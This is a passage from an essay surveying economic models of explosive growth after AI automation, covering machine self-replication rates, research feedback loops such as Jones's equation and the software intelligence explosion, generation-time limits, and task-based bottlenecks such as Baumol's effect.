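Delays matter more when machines are more productive. If machinery were ten times as productive, the economy would double every seven weeks without delays, but doubling would take more than six months with the one-year delay. With that delay, the tenfold gain in productivity raises growth less than fourfold, and building machines faster becomes more useful than making them more productive.

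Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder counts about half the construction time as delay, since builders don't need all the materials on the first day. With a delay of two years for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, the economy takes 1.4 years to double under emergency use, compared with 0.9 years without delays. Delays of ordinary length would therefore slow this kind of growth but not prevent it.

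### Metals and fuel

As miners use up the best deposits, each tonne of metal takes more equipment to extract. Binder estimates that in an economy five times its present size, copper mining would need twice as much equipment per tonne, and iron mining only 1.2 times as much. Mining is such a small part of the economy that the extra equipment would barely affect growth, and manufacturers can replace much of the copper with aluminium.

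Oil is a bigger problem. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Under emergency use, and before counting delays or consumption, an economy would double in 0.9 years if it burned fossil fuels as cheaply as today, 1.4 years if it ran on nuclear power, and about 1.5 years if it ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage. One reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

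In his summary table, Binder allows for poorer ores and a switch to renewable power by doubling the equipment needed for mining and fuel. Under emergency use, this raises the doubling time only from 0.9 to 1.0 years, well below his own figure for solar power with batteries. Applying roughly the same delays and saving to the solar economy gives growth of about 22 percent a year and a doubling time of about 3.5 years. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth "explosive" only when world output rises by more than 30 percent in a year. The comparison is inexact because Binder measures physical production rather than the value of output, but a clean power supply at the costs he projects for 2030 could determine whether growth passes that threshold.

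### Better production methods

Firms chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In the third part of the series, Binder asks what would happen if they chose again, using only methods that exist or have existed. Firms could do without offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments, and badly run plants could copy the methods of well-run ones. Firms could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a 30-year lifespan is of little use in an economy that will soon replace most of its equipment.

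Older production methods could also help machines build more machines faster. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with equipment, so it now needs more equipment for the same output. If labour were free, the economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as today's could. In Binder's analysis, producers of 97 comparable goods can choose among methods from five different years, and they often choose the older ones.

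Combining these changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, allowing for delays but not for consumption or resource depletion. With the earlier assumptions about saving, it becomes about 7 to 14 months. The estimate is less certain than the one for current methods because nobody knows how cheaply engineers could build short-lived equipment, or how well a 1940s steelworks would run with robots.

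The fourth part considers how fast energy production could double with technology that engineers might develop over several decades. Binder designs a solar power system for fast reproduction, with panels that need to last only a year. Even with a 1,000-kilometre grid and overnight storage, the system would produce as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. After he adds the energy needed for factories and some unavoidable delays, the shortest doubling time is 16 days.

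That limit applies only to energy, and it would not rule out the monthly doubling that Hanson expects in an economy of emulations. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could be slower to multiply. Binder's fastest estimate of the doubling time for the whole economy with known methods is about four months.

### From directed workers to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar, in *The industrial explosion*, divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, using cameras and earphones to tell each one what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better work would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and moving former office workers into manual jobs would double it again. They round the combined gain to tenfold and think it could take a few years. The last doubling looks too high, because adding workers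 without adding tools brings diminishing returns.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could build more robots once they take over physical work. They note that American manufacturers produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI could shorten it. A separate calculation starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Allowing for new factories raises this to between one and two years, and cheap AI planning lowers it to about one.

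Davidson and Hadshar's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, while their appendix ends with "a few years". Both are much shorter than the six years the world's robots most recently took to double in number. Their agreement with Binder is weaker support than it looks, because they thank him for suggesting one of their two methods, and both his estimate and theirs assume that people reinvest all output.

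They also expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. Suppose the number of robots doubles three times before their cost halves, roughly the historical pace of improvement for the whole economy. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. In this model, the number of robots would become infinite within six years, but they estimate that the limited energy from the sun would stop growth at around 100 trillion humanoid robots. If the machines that make robots improved more slowly than the robots, this would limit the acceleration long before then.

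The last stage is nanotechnology, machines that build things on a very small scale. Small things are generally quicker to make: fruit fly populations can double in days, whereas rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar infer that tiny machines might double in days or weeks, but they acknowledge that small replicators might be too simple to rebuild an economy. In the discussion under *The industrial explosion*, one of them also accepted that evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. These animals show that fast reproduction is possible, but they provide little evidence about when anyone could build such machines.

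### Customers and governments

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be "buying a car every other day" if the economy kept doubling. Another reader replied that factories don't need consumers to expand, since their owners might want more factories, or weapons for an arms race. Growth could then technically continue without consumers, but the forecast would depend on whether a few owners or governments wanted another doubling, and they might not.

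Ordinary demand could still absorb much more output. According to Binder, giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than three doublings. But poor people would need some way to pay for the goods, and many of them might have lost their wages.

Binder thinks regulation would delay such growth but could hardly stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than one that banned them. This is plausible for a ban that lasts decades. But his fast doublings happen over a few years, when slow permits could matter a great deal, and his faster estimates assume that approvals take no time. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is.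 Binder partly concedes this, writing that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens.

In 1945 Leontief used this method to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Binder applies it to a larger question, an economy in which machinery has 16 times its present share of output and nobody works. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that every prediction of explosive growth extends a model beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen it work.

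### Chips, memory and power

Input-output tables can also miss a shortage, because they treat every dollar of electronics as interchangeable and so can't show whether the world could quickly produce more of the most advanced chips. Several readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought chip supply might be the main obstacle, and one expected AI to soon be shorter of chips than of money or energy. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that producers can make up for long construction times by starting more factories at once. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail.

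The chip industry may be able to expand its older production lines fairly easily, but extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, could be much harder to scale up. Memory, the starting point of Li and Bye's estimate of future AI agents, is also in short supply. One reader called this shortage a good example of what happens when demand suddenly speeds up.

So far these shortages have not stopped AI computing power from doubling about every seven months, faster than the whole economy Binder describes could double with present methods. But AI is still a small part of the economy, so it can take chips, memory and electricity from other uses. Some of its growth also comes from better chips rather than more factories. Suppose data centres use 2 percent of a country's electricity and double their use every year, while total supply takes four years to double.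 They would need a quarter of the supply after five years and all of it after seven and a half. From then on, their electricity use could grow no faster than the supply.

All these rates are exponential, but they lead to very different forecasts. A million robots would outnumber people after 13 doublings, which would take six and a half years at one doubling every six months, but about 45 years at the 3.5-year doubling time of the solar economy. Programs that run on existing chips can multiply sooner, and better software lets the same chips run more of them. Once all the chips are in use, running more copies requires more chips, and the slowest industry in the supply chain limits how fast those can be made.

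## How more researchers speed up research

When every chip is busy, an owner can still add digital workers by making the software more efficient. If digital workers do the research that improves the software, each improvement lets the same chips run more researchers, who look for the next improvement. This loop may speed up or slow down, depending on how much the extra researchers add to progress and how quickly the remaining ideas become harder to find. Economists first worked out the theory for human researchers.

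### More people, more ideas

Any number of people can benefit from copying a better plough, and a larger population has more people who might invent one. When food limits the population, better technology also lets it grow, and the additional people have more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). According to Ord, Kremer found that the population's growth rate over the past million years was roughly proportional to its size. Under that rule, a population that grows by 0.1 percent a year at 100 million grows by 0.2 percent at 200 million and by 1 percent at a billion. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so growth is hyperbolic.

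World output shows a similar pattern. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. If this trend continued, growth would reach 30 percent within a few decades.

But the loop broke in about 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they became richer. Extra output still paid for machines and research, but it no longer produced extra people. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown by a steady 2 percent a year. Davidson argues that digital workers could restore the loop, because extra output would buy more of them. The early data are as sparse here as they were for Hanson's eras. Still, unlike a curve fitted to the data, this explanation accounts for both the long acceleration and its end.

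Few economists seem to expect a new acceleration. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year, on average, up to 2100. The organisers had shown them growth rates for the twentieth century but told them nothing about the longer history or about AI, so their answers may reflect what they had in mind at the time. Davidson also considers stagnation plausible. If digital researchers never arrive and the human population stops growing, the number of researchers will eventually stop growing too.

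### The research equation

Most of the recent work uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β).

The left side is the speed at which technology, A, improves. L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The duplication parameter λ is the percentage rise in the pace of research when the number of researchers rises by 1 percent. λ is below 1 when researchers working at the same time repeat each other's work. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace.

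The idea-difficulty parameter β measures how strongly past progress makes further progress harder. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ·L^λ·A^(−β).

If β is 0.4, the growth rate that the same researchers can produce falls by 24 percent each time technology doubles. With a fixed number of researchers, technology therefore keeps improving, but its growth slows and can't stay exponential. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.3 years, the tenth takes 12, and all ten together take 47.

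To keep the growth rate constant, L must grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at

g = (λ/β)·n.

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. It is how many times technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, if that effort has grown steadily. In this theory, progress over the last century was exponential because the number of researchers grew exponentially. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the theory also limits long-run growth in an economy of human workers to roughly the fastest rate at which populations grow. That rate is about 3 percent a year, which fits the historical record.

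### When the researchers are programs

For digital researchers, A can stand for the efficiency of the software that runs them. Their number is then

L = C·A,

where C is the computing power devoted to research, measured by the number of researchers it could run at the start. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ. New ideas also become harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, so that r exceeds 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r equals 1, progress is exponential, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both versions of r have a threshold at 1 but differ elsewhere, so an estimate of one can't be used for the other.

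The table shows what the equation predicts if λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The last row shows the same ten doublings with a fixed number of researchers.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r | 1.25 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ord's exponent | 1.1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 12 months | 26 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 7.5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
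| The same with a fixed number of researchers | 47 years | 75 years | 139 years |

Progress can accelerate without being fast. With β at 0.4, it accelerates until, in the equation, efficiency becomes infinite just before the end of the fifteenth year. But the first ten doublings still take 7.5 years, only a quarter less than at a constant rate. The first three take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months, a change that would be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

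The number of researchers at the start can matter more than r. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more digital researchers than there are leading human ones. If automation multiplied the research workforce by 100 and λ were 0.5, research would immediately speed up tenfold. Efficiency would then double ten times in 1.5 years, even if r were 0.8. So a slowing loop that starts with such a jump could produce a thousandfold gain in a fifth of the time an accelerating loop would take without one.

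### Estimating whether the loop accelerates

Technology eventually settles into growing r times as fast as research effort, so r can be estimated by dividing technology's historical growth rate by that of research effort. If software efficiency had doubled every year while research effort doubled every 18 months, r would be 1.5. Eth and Davidson measure effort by the number of human researchers. According to a Forethought summary of their findings, AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so in their model progress would accelerate. They think the first systems able to automate AI development might create dramatically better ones within months, without additional chips.

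The weak point of the simple division is that it measures effort by the number of people, although AI researchers have also had more and more computing power for their experiments. If those experiments produced much of the progress, total effort grew faster than the number of people, and r is lower than the simple division gives. The loop would also weaken once the supply of chips was fixed. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden allow for this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates researchers' thinking and computing power for experiments as separate inputs. The amount of thinking rises as the software improves, while the computing power for experiments stays constant.

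Software is also only one part of the process. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50 percent that automated software research could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It gives 65 percent for research on better chips and 80 percent for the production of more chips. These figures are judgements. The routes with higher odds also tend to be slower, since new software can be in use within weeks or months, while a new chip factory usually takes years.

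The wider economy has a similar loop. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A·K^b, where K includes digital workers as well as other machines. Suppose society doubles its spending on both machines and research and keeps it at the new level relative to the old path. The machines multiply output by 2^b, and better technology eventually multiplies it by 2^r. If

b + r > 1,

output more than doubles, so there is more than twice as much to invest in the next round, and growth is hyperbolic.

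They take r = 0.32 for the American economy from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues. This value is far too low for research to accelerate by itself, but it means b only has to exceed 0.68. The exponents in Hanson's 2001 model sum to 0.77, so his model would also meet that condition if technology responded to research in this way.

Growth can also be very fast without any research. With technology constant, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would grow by more than 30 percent a year if a digital worker cost less than

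$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that society invests. At their estimate of $15,000 per worker, investing 20 percent is enough. At $50,000 it would take about 46 percent. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against much confidence in that figure, partly because they find several counterarguments credible, though not decisive.

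### Loops that strengthen each other

A field whose own return to research is below 1 can still be part of an accelerating process. Suppose software research and chip research each have a return of 0.6. A fixed number of chips runs the researchers in both fields, and better designs replace old ones as soon as they are ready. Progress in either field alone would slow down. But better software and better chips both increase how much research the same number of chips can do. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore adds 0.6 doublings of research capacity from software and 0.6 from chips. The total, 1.2, is above 1, so progress accelerates.

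Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, develop a general model of this kind. Progress in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the diminishing returns. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they restate this condition as a requirement that each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

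Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When they fully automate software research and 5 percent of research tasks elsewhere, the model reaches a singularity within six years. This result holds even when there are tasks that AI cannot yet do, if automation spreads through them fast enough.

The six-year figure comes from one calibration, and the earlier table suggests that it could change greatly with different parameters. With β at 0.4, the equation's solution becomes infinite after 15 years. With β at 0.475, which still gives an r above 1, this takes 58 years. Rough estimates of the parameters can therefore support acceleration but not a particular date. The result about several sectors is more robust than the date because it doesn't require software research to pass the threshold alone.

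### If ideas keep getting harder to find

Bloom and his co-authors found falling research productivity in every area they examined. In the United States as a whole, it halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort over that period to maintain its growth rate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) cites this result against forecasts in which research speeds up further research.

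The result doesn't by itself contradict those forecasts, because Jones's equation already includes falling research productivity whenever β is above zero. Research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by about 5.3 percent a year. With r at 0.32, technology grows by 1.7 percent a year, fairly close to America's actual growth, though the numbers would differ between sectors. Under the same equation, if the number of digital researchers kept doubling every 5.4 months, as the capacity for running agents recently did, technology would eventually double every 17 months. This could continue only while someone paid for the extra chips. After that, progress would depend on whether the researchers' own discoveries could replace the spending.

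*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* relies on this difference in growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster. Once the two are similar in size, total effort will grow much faster than it ever has. The paper argues that a century of technological progress would then take less than ten years.

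Bloom's figure can be used to estimate how many researchers that would require. At the usual pace, a century of progress needs 7.7 doublings of effort, so the research workforce ends up about 200 times larger than it began. Making the same progress in a decade means going ten times faster, which takes 100 times as many researchers at every stage if λ is 0.5. The world would therefore need 100 times today's research workforce at the start of the decade and about 20,000 times at the end. After the initial jump, the workforce would have to double every 16 months, which is slower than AI computing power has been growing. But the calculation assumes that every researcher is equally useful in every field, and experiments on people, animals or large machines won't go ten times faster just because there are more researchers.

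The philosopher David Thorstad also uses the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that sustained acceleration is a strong claim, so those who make it must supply strong evidence. He seems right about the burden of proof, since an r only slightly below 1 reverses the conclusion. But evidence that ideas get harder to find shows only that β is above zero. To rule out acceleration, a critic would also have to show that β is at least as large as λ and that the other loops don't make up the difference.

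### Whether the return to research stays the same

The Foundation for American Innovation essay makes a better objection, that r may not be constant. Its author expects the return of 0.32 to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. He compares a vast supply of digital workers to guest workers in Qatar, who are so numerous that each adds very little. The comparison is about production rather than research, and Qatar does not increase its other inputs as fast as its workforce. Still, an estimate from decades in which research effort grew by 5 percent a year may be a poor guide to a year in which it grows a hundredfold.

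The essay also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity tends to rise by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. In the United States, he finds that the yearly amount changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread. If he is right, the percentage growth rate of technology drifts towards zero while the number of researchers keeps multiplying, so r falls as technology advances. The essay therefore expects AI to raise the yearly amount, perhaps dramatically and for some time, but never to sustain growth of 30 percent a year. Davidson's figures give some evidence for constant percentages, since they show income per person in the United States growing by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. However, productivity and income per person are different measures, and over short periods a straight line and an exponential fit the data about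 equally well.

The essay also argues that increasing returns in one line of research may not add up to increasing returns across the economy. A pizzeria that spends its revenue on better ways of making pizza may enjoy increasing returns, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't necessarily help with those. If each new product needs its own research, more researchers may be spread over more products instead of improving any of them faster. This is a serious problem for older models in which a larger population permanently raises the growth rate, an implication Jones designed his equation partly to avoid. The objection is weaker for software that runs AI, because a single improvement to a general model can make digital workers cheaper in both pizza and hamburger research.

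The essay calls the models "knife-edge" because growth dies out if the exponent on machines is slightly below 1 and becomes infinite if it is slightly above. The condition b + r > 1 partly resolves this problem. With r at 0.32, any b above 0.68 gives hyperbolic growth, so the forecast doesn't need b to have one exact value. But the threshold has only moved to b + r = 1, and nobody knows the value of r in an economy full of digital researchers well enough to be sure which side that economy would be on.

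### How many researchers can work at once

Two factories with the same equipment can make twice as many cars as one, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses this difference to question the constant λ in Jones's equation. The equation allows for duplication, but it also implies that technology can advance as fast as anyone likes, given enough researchers.

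Trammell's example is a robot factory whose engineers want to make robots more cheaply. Productivity won't double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team. They have to find possible improvements, try them and test the results, probably several times. A good simulator could let many engineers test their ideas at once, but they would have to build it first. At any moment, existing tools limit how many researchers can do useful work.

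Trammell identifies two reasons for such a maximum in AI research. Some computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones to finish, so more chips allow more experiments but don't shorten any of them. A million researchers must also each find something useful to do, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Programs should coordinate more easily than people, because they can start with the same weights and share code and records without years of training. Trammell thinks switching from human to digital researchers could therefore raise the maximum sharply, but only once. After that, raising it further is a research problem like any other.

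Suppose again that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, and that the maximum number of useful researchers already limits progress. If that maximum doubles whenever software efficiency doubles, ten doublings still take 7.5 years. If it rises by between 74 and 100 percent each time, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. At 74 percent, every doubling takes a year, and below 74 percent, progress slows down. These possibilities roughly match three cases that Trammell describes: an unchanged explosion, a delayed one, and faster growth that does not keep accelerating.

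Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. He objects mainly to inferring one, and especially its date, from historical growth rates. In the past there were few enough researchers that tools for working in parallel were rarely the main constraint, so the record is little guide to what happens when there are suddenly too many. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, his model rules out an explosion from software alone. If it has improved faster, the answer depends on something researchers have hardly measured. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed time. This would distinguish how much research slows because agents work in parallel from how much it slows because the easy ideas run out.

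### How long each round takes

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, so each small gain in efficiency immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, developers have to design a change, train a model or build a chip, and put the result to use before the next round can benefit. Ord calls the length of such a round the generation time.

Waiting for each round to end makes an enormous difference when growth is hyperbolic. Suppose that efficiency, A, starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A², with time in years. The table compares this continuous growth with a process that makes the same kind of progress in separate rounds, with researchers using the old software until each round ends.

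| Time | Continuous | Monthly rounds | Three-month rounds | Yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 12 months | no finite value | 6.9 | 3.7 | 2 |
| 18 months | no finite value | 5.9 million | 19 | 2 |
| 24 months | no finite value | more than 10^300 | 3,200 | 6 |

The processes with separate rounds never reach infinity, because any period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount. Growth is still super-exponential, and with monthly rounds it becomes so fast that some physical limit would stop it in reality. But by the date when the continuous equation becomes infinite, a developer with three-month rounds has improved less than fourfold.

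Ord proves that growth in such a process can be singular only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the gains add up to more than any limit. The gain per round can stay the same or even shrink slowly. If the rounds never become shorter than some minimum, no gain per round, however large, can produce a singularity. He concludes that people should normally expect a feedback loop with increasing returns to produce growth that is super-exponential but not singular, although such growth seems like a rare exception in continuous models.

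### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

In a 1985 model by Solomonoff, the researchers run on the computers they improve, as in Yudkowsky's forecast. Each doubling of speed therefore halves the time to the next, so if the first doubling takes two years, an endless series of doublings takes four years in total. Faster computers speed up each researcher instead of adding more researchers, so neither duplicated work nor a limit on parallel work slows progress in the model.

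The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even if the speed doesn't double each time. If the second generation of computers is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast, and so on, the rounds last 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months, and the total grows without limit. If the second generation is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times as fast, and so on, the total is only about 3.3 years. The threshold for a finite total lies just above the first pattern.

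Solomonoff's result depends on two assumptions that rarely hold. The first is that each doubling of computer speed requires the same amount of research. If each required twice as much as the last, researchers who also worked twice as fast would take two years every time, and speed would grow only exponentially. The second is that everything involved in a doubling speeds up along with the researchers. Suppose that building and installing new computers prevents any doubling from taking less than three months. The first five doublings then take four years, and computers are 32 times as fast on the date when their speed becomes infinite in the original model. After that, speed grows at a steady 16-fold a year.

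Real loops differ greatly in length. According to Ord, developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography would take decades, improving a model's initial training takes months, and changing the program around a model can take seconds. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what determines an AI system's ability, so they will probably run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones advance too. Eth and Davidson considered whether AI could keep shortening the time needed to train its successor. Doing so forever would satisfy Ord's condition, but he expects training time to reach a minimum.

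He therefore finds a sequence of phases plausible. Progress is first exponential at human speed. The growth rate then rises as AI takes over the research and shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get much shorter, progress settles into a faster exponential, then flattens as efficiency or ability approaches a ceiling. Models of accelerating growth would fit the second phase well but not the later ones.

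### What early measurements can show

An explosion would be hard to recognise from its first few months. Suppose ability, on some agreed scale, grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. In the usual equation, rising growth rates mean a singularity. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, ability would increase about 310-fold in a year and never become infinite. Ord argues that measurements over a limited range can't show whether growth is singular without assuming the form of the equation, because the answer depends on what happens at levels nobody has reached. Tracking how quickly each kind of round gets shorter would be more informative, and he suggests that governments might require the leading developers to report their generation times.

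The choice of measure also matters. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. This time could become infinite on a particular date, but that would mean only that the system had become perfectly reliable at the tasks measured. In the usual equation, A measures efficiency. Even unlimited efficiency might leave programs poor at work that has no clear way to check answers, since much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems with checkable answers.

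Ord does not conclude from this that automated research would be slow or safe. If it made progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring what human researchers would have achieved in a decade.

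## Work that copies cannot do

Most of the growth rates so far assume that digital workers can do nearly every job. Suppose they can do only some jobs, but their owners can add as many of them as they like. A builder with unlimited free design work, for example, still needs people to lay the bricks. How far output can rise then depends on how much work is left to people and how easily the economy can do without that work.

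### Complementary tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat the economy as a long list of tasks. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so a surplus of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. One person can do one unit of any task. After engineers automate a task, one machine can do the same. If the machines are digital workers, output is

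Y = [a·(K/a)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·(L/(1−a))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where a is the share of tasks that engineers have automated, K is the number of digital workers and L is the number of people. Digital workers spread evenly over the automated tasks, and people spread evenly over the rest. Without any automation, output is simply L.

The table shows an economy with 100 people in which digital workers can do half the tasks and σ is 0.5. Pay is in units of what one person produced before automation.

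| Digital workers | Output | Share of spending on automated tasks | Earnings of each digital worker | Pay of each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 364 | 9% | 0.033 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 396 | 1% | 0.0004 | 3.9 |
| No limit | 400 | 0% | 0 | 4.0 |

The first hundred digital workers double output, but the next 9,900 can't double it again. Spending on the automated tasks falls from half of all spending to 1 percent, even though digital workers do a hundred times as much of that work. This is Baumol's effect, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When an industry becomes much more productive, its product gets cheaper, and if customers don't want much more of it, they spend a smaller share of their income on it, as happened with farming. Most spending then goes to the industries that have improved least, so growth depends mainly on them.

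The table weakens step 3 of the argument from copying. When the number of copies rises from 100 to 1,000, each earns 97 percent less, and together they earn only a third of what the first hundred earned. Unless copies were extremely cheap, their owners would stop buying them long before output approached 400. Contrary to Hanson's result, people's pay rises, because the copies can't compete for the remaining jobs.

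### The ceiling on output

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. As the number of digital workers grows, the first term in the brackets therefore shrinks towards zero, which leaves

Y = [(1−a)·(L/(1−a))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L·(1−a)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Output can't exceed this amount, however many digital workers there are. The next table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what people would produce alone. At σ = 0, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions.

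| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 2,150 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 4.6 million |

A bottleneck limits output, but the limit can be very high. Part of the gain comes from people moving from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If only a tenth of the tasks remain, people can do ten times as much of each. At σ = 0, this is the whole gain. At higher values of σ, an unlimited supply of the automated tasks adds to it.

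The bottleneck also has no effect until there are enough copies. With 99 percent of tasks automated, an economy with 99 digital workers per person produces exactly as much as it would if digital workers could do everything, because it still has enough people for the last 1 percent. If digital workers started out equal in number to people, their number could double six times before the last 1 percent limited output. At σ = 0.5, the economy would need about 9,800 digital workers per person to reach half its output ceiling.

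### Growth as the human share shrinks

Growth from copying ends at the ceiling unless engineers keep automating tasks, shrinking the share left to people. If that share falls at a constant percentage rate, the ceiling rises exponentially, at that rate divided by 1−σ. To raise the ceiling by 30 percent a year, machines would have to take over about 12 percent of the remaining tasks each year if σ is 0.5, or 17 percent if σ is 0.3. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent automation raises the ceiling by the same factor as going from zero to 90 percent.

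In one simulation, Aghion and colleagues start with no automation and then automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady rate. The owners of machines end up with about a third of all income and workers with two-thirds, even as the share of tasks that people do approaches zero. Each newly automated task adds to the owners' share, but the falling price of what machines already do reduces it. The model can therefore explain how two centuries of automation produced neither explosive growth nor a collapse in labour's share. If automation is fast enough relative to investment, however, the owners' share goes to 100 percent and the economy behaves like the AK model.

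The same reasoning applies to research. If engineers automate part of it once and then stop, technology reaches a higher level, but its long-run growth rate stays the same. If they keep automating, a fixed number of scientists can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as continually adding scientists. Suppose the number of scientists grows by 1 percent a year, the return to research is 0.32 and σ is 0.5. Technology would grow by about 0.3 percent a year without further automation, but by about 3.5 percent if machines took over 5 percent of the remaining research tasks each year.

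Aghion and colleagues find that if σ is below 1, automation can produce explosive growth only if machines can do every task. If σ equals 1, it can do so once machines can do a large enough share of tasks. They also describe how fast machines could slow invention. Suppose each invention needs a first step that machines do almost instantly and a second step that only people can do. If a newer invention displaces each one almost at once, nobody can earn much from the human step, and firms stop paying for it.

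### Weak links in the American economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a richer version of the task model to estimate how much such tasks, which they call weak links, have held back American business since 1950. To count automated tasks, they had ChatGPT's research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines did in each decade. On this count, machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

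Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, the average in a review of estimates for capital and labour. With these numbers, the shrinking human share would by itself make labour about 2.4 percent more productive each year. That is slightly more than the 2.3 percent they measure, which leaves almost nothing to attribute to other causes.

They find that automating a task brings no immediate gain, because a firm switches to a machine when the machine costs the same as a person. The gain comes later because machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept using better machines in the tasks already automated, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) would not have happened.

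These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If machines took over tasks at half the measured rate, the 3.6-point advantage would fall to 0.1 points. Other evidence that tasks are complementary doesn't rely on those judgements. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. Baumol's effect would produce this fall as computing gets cheaper if σ is below 1.

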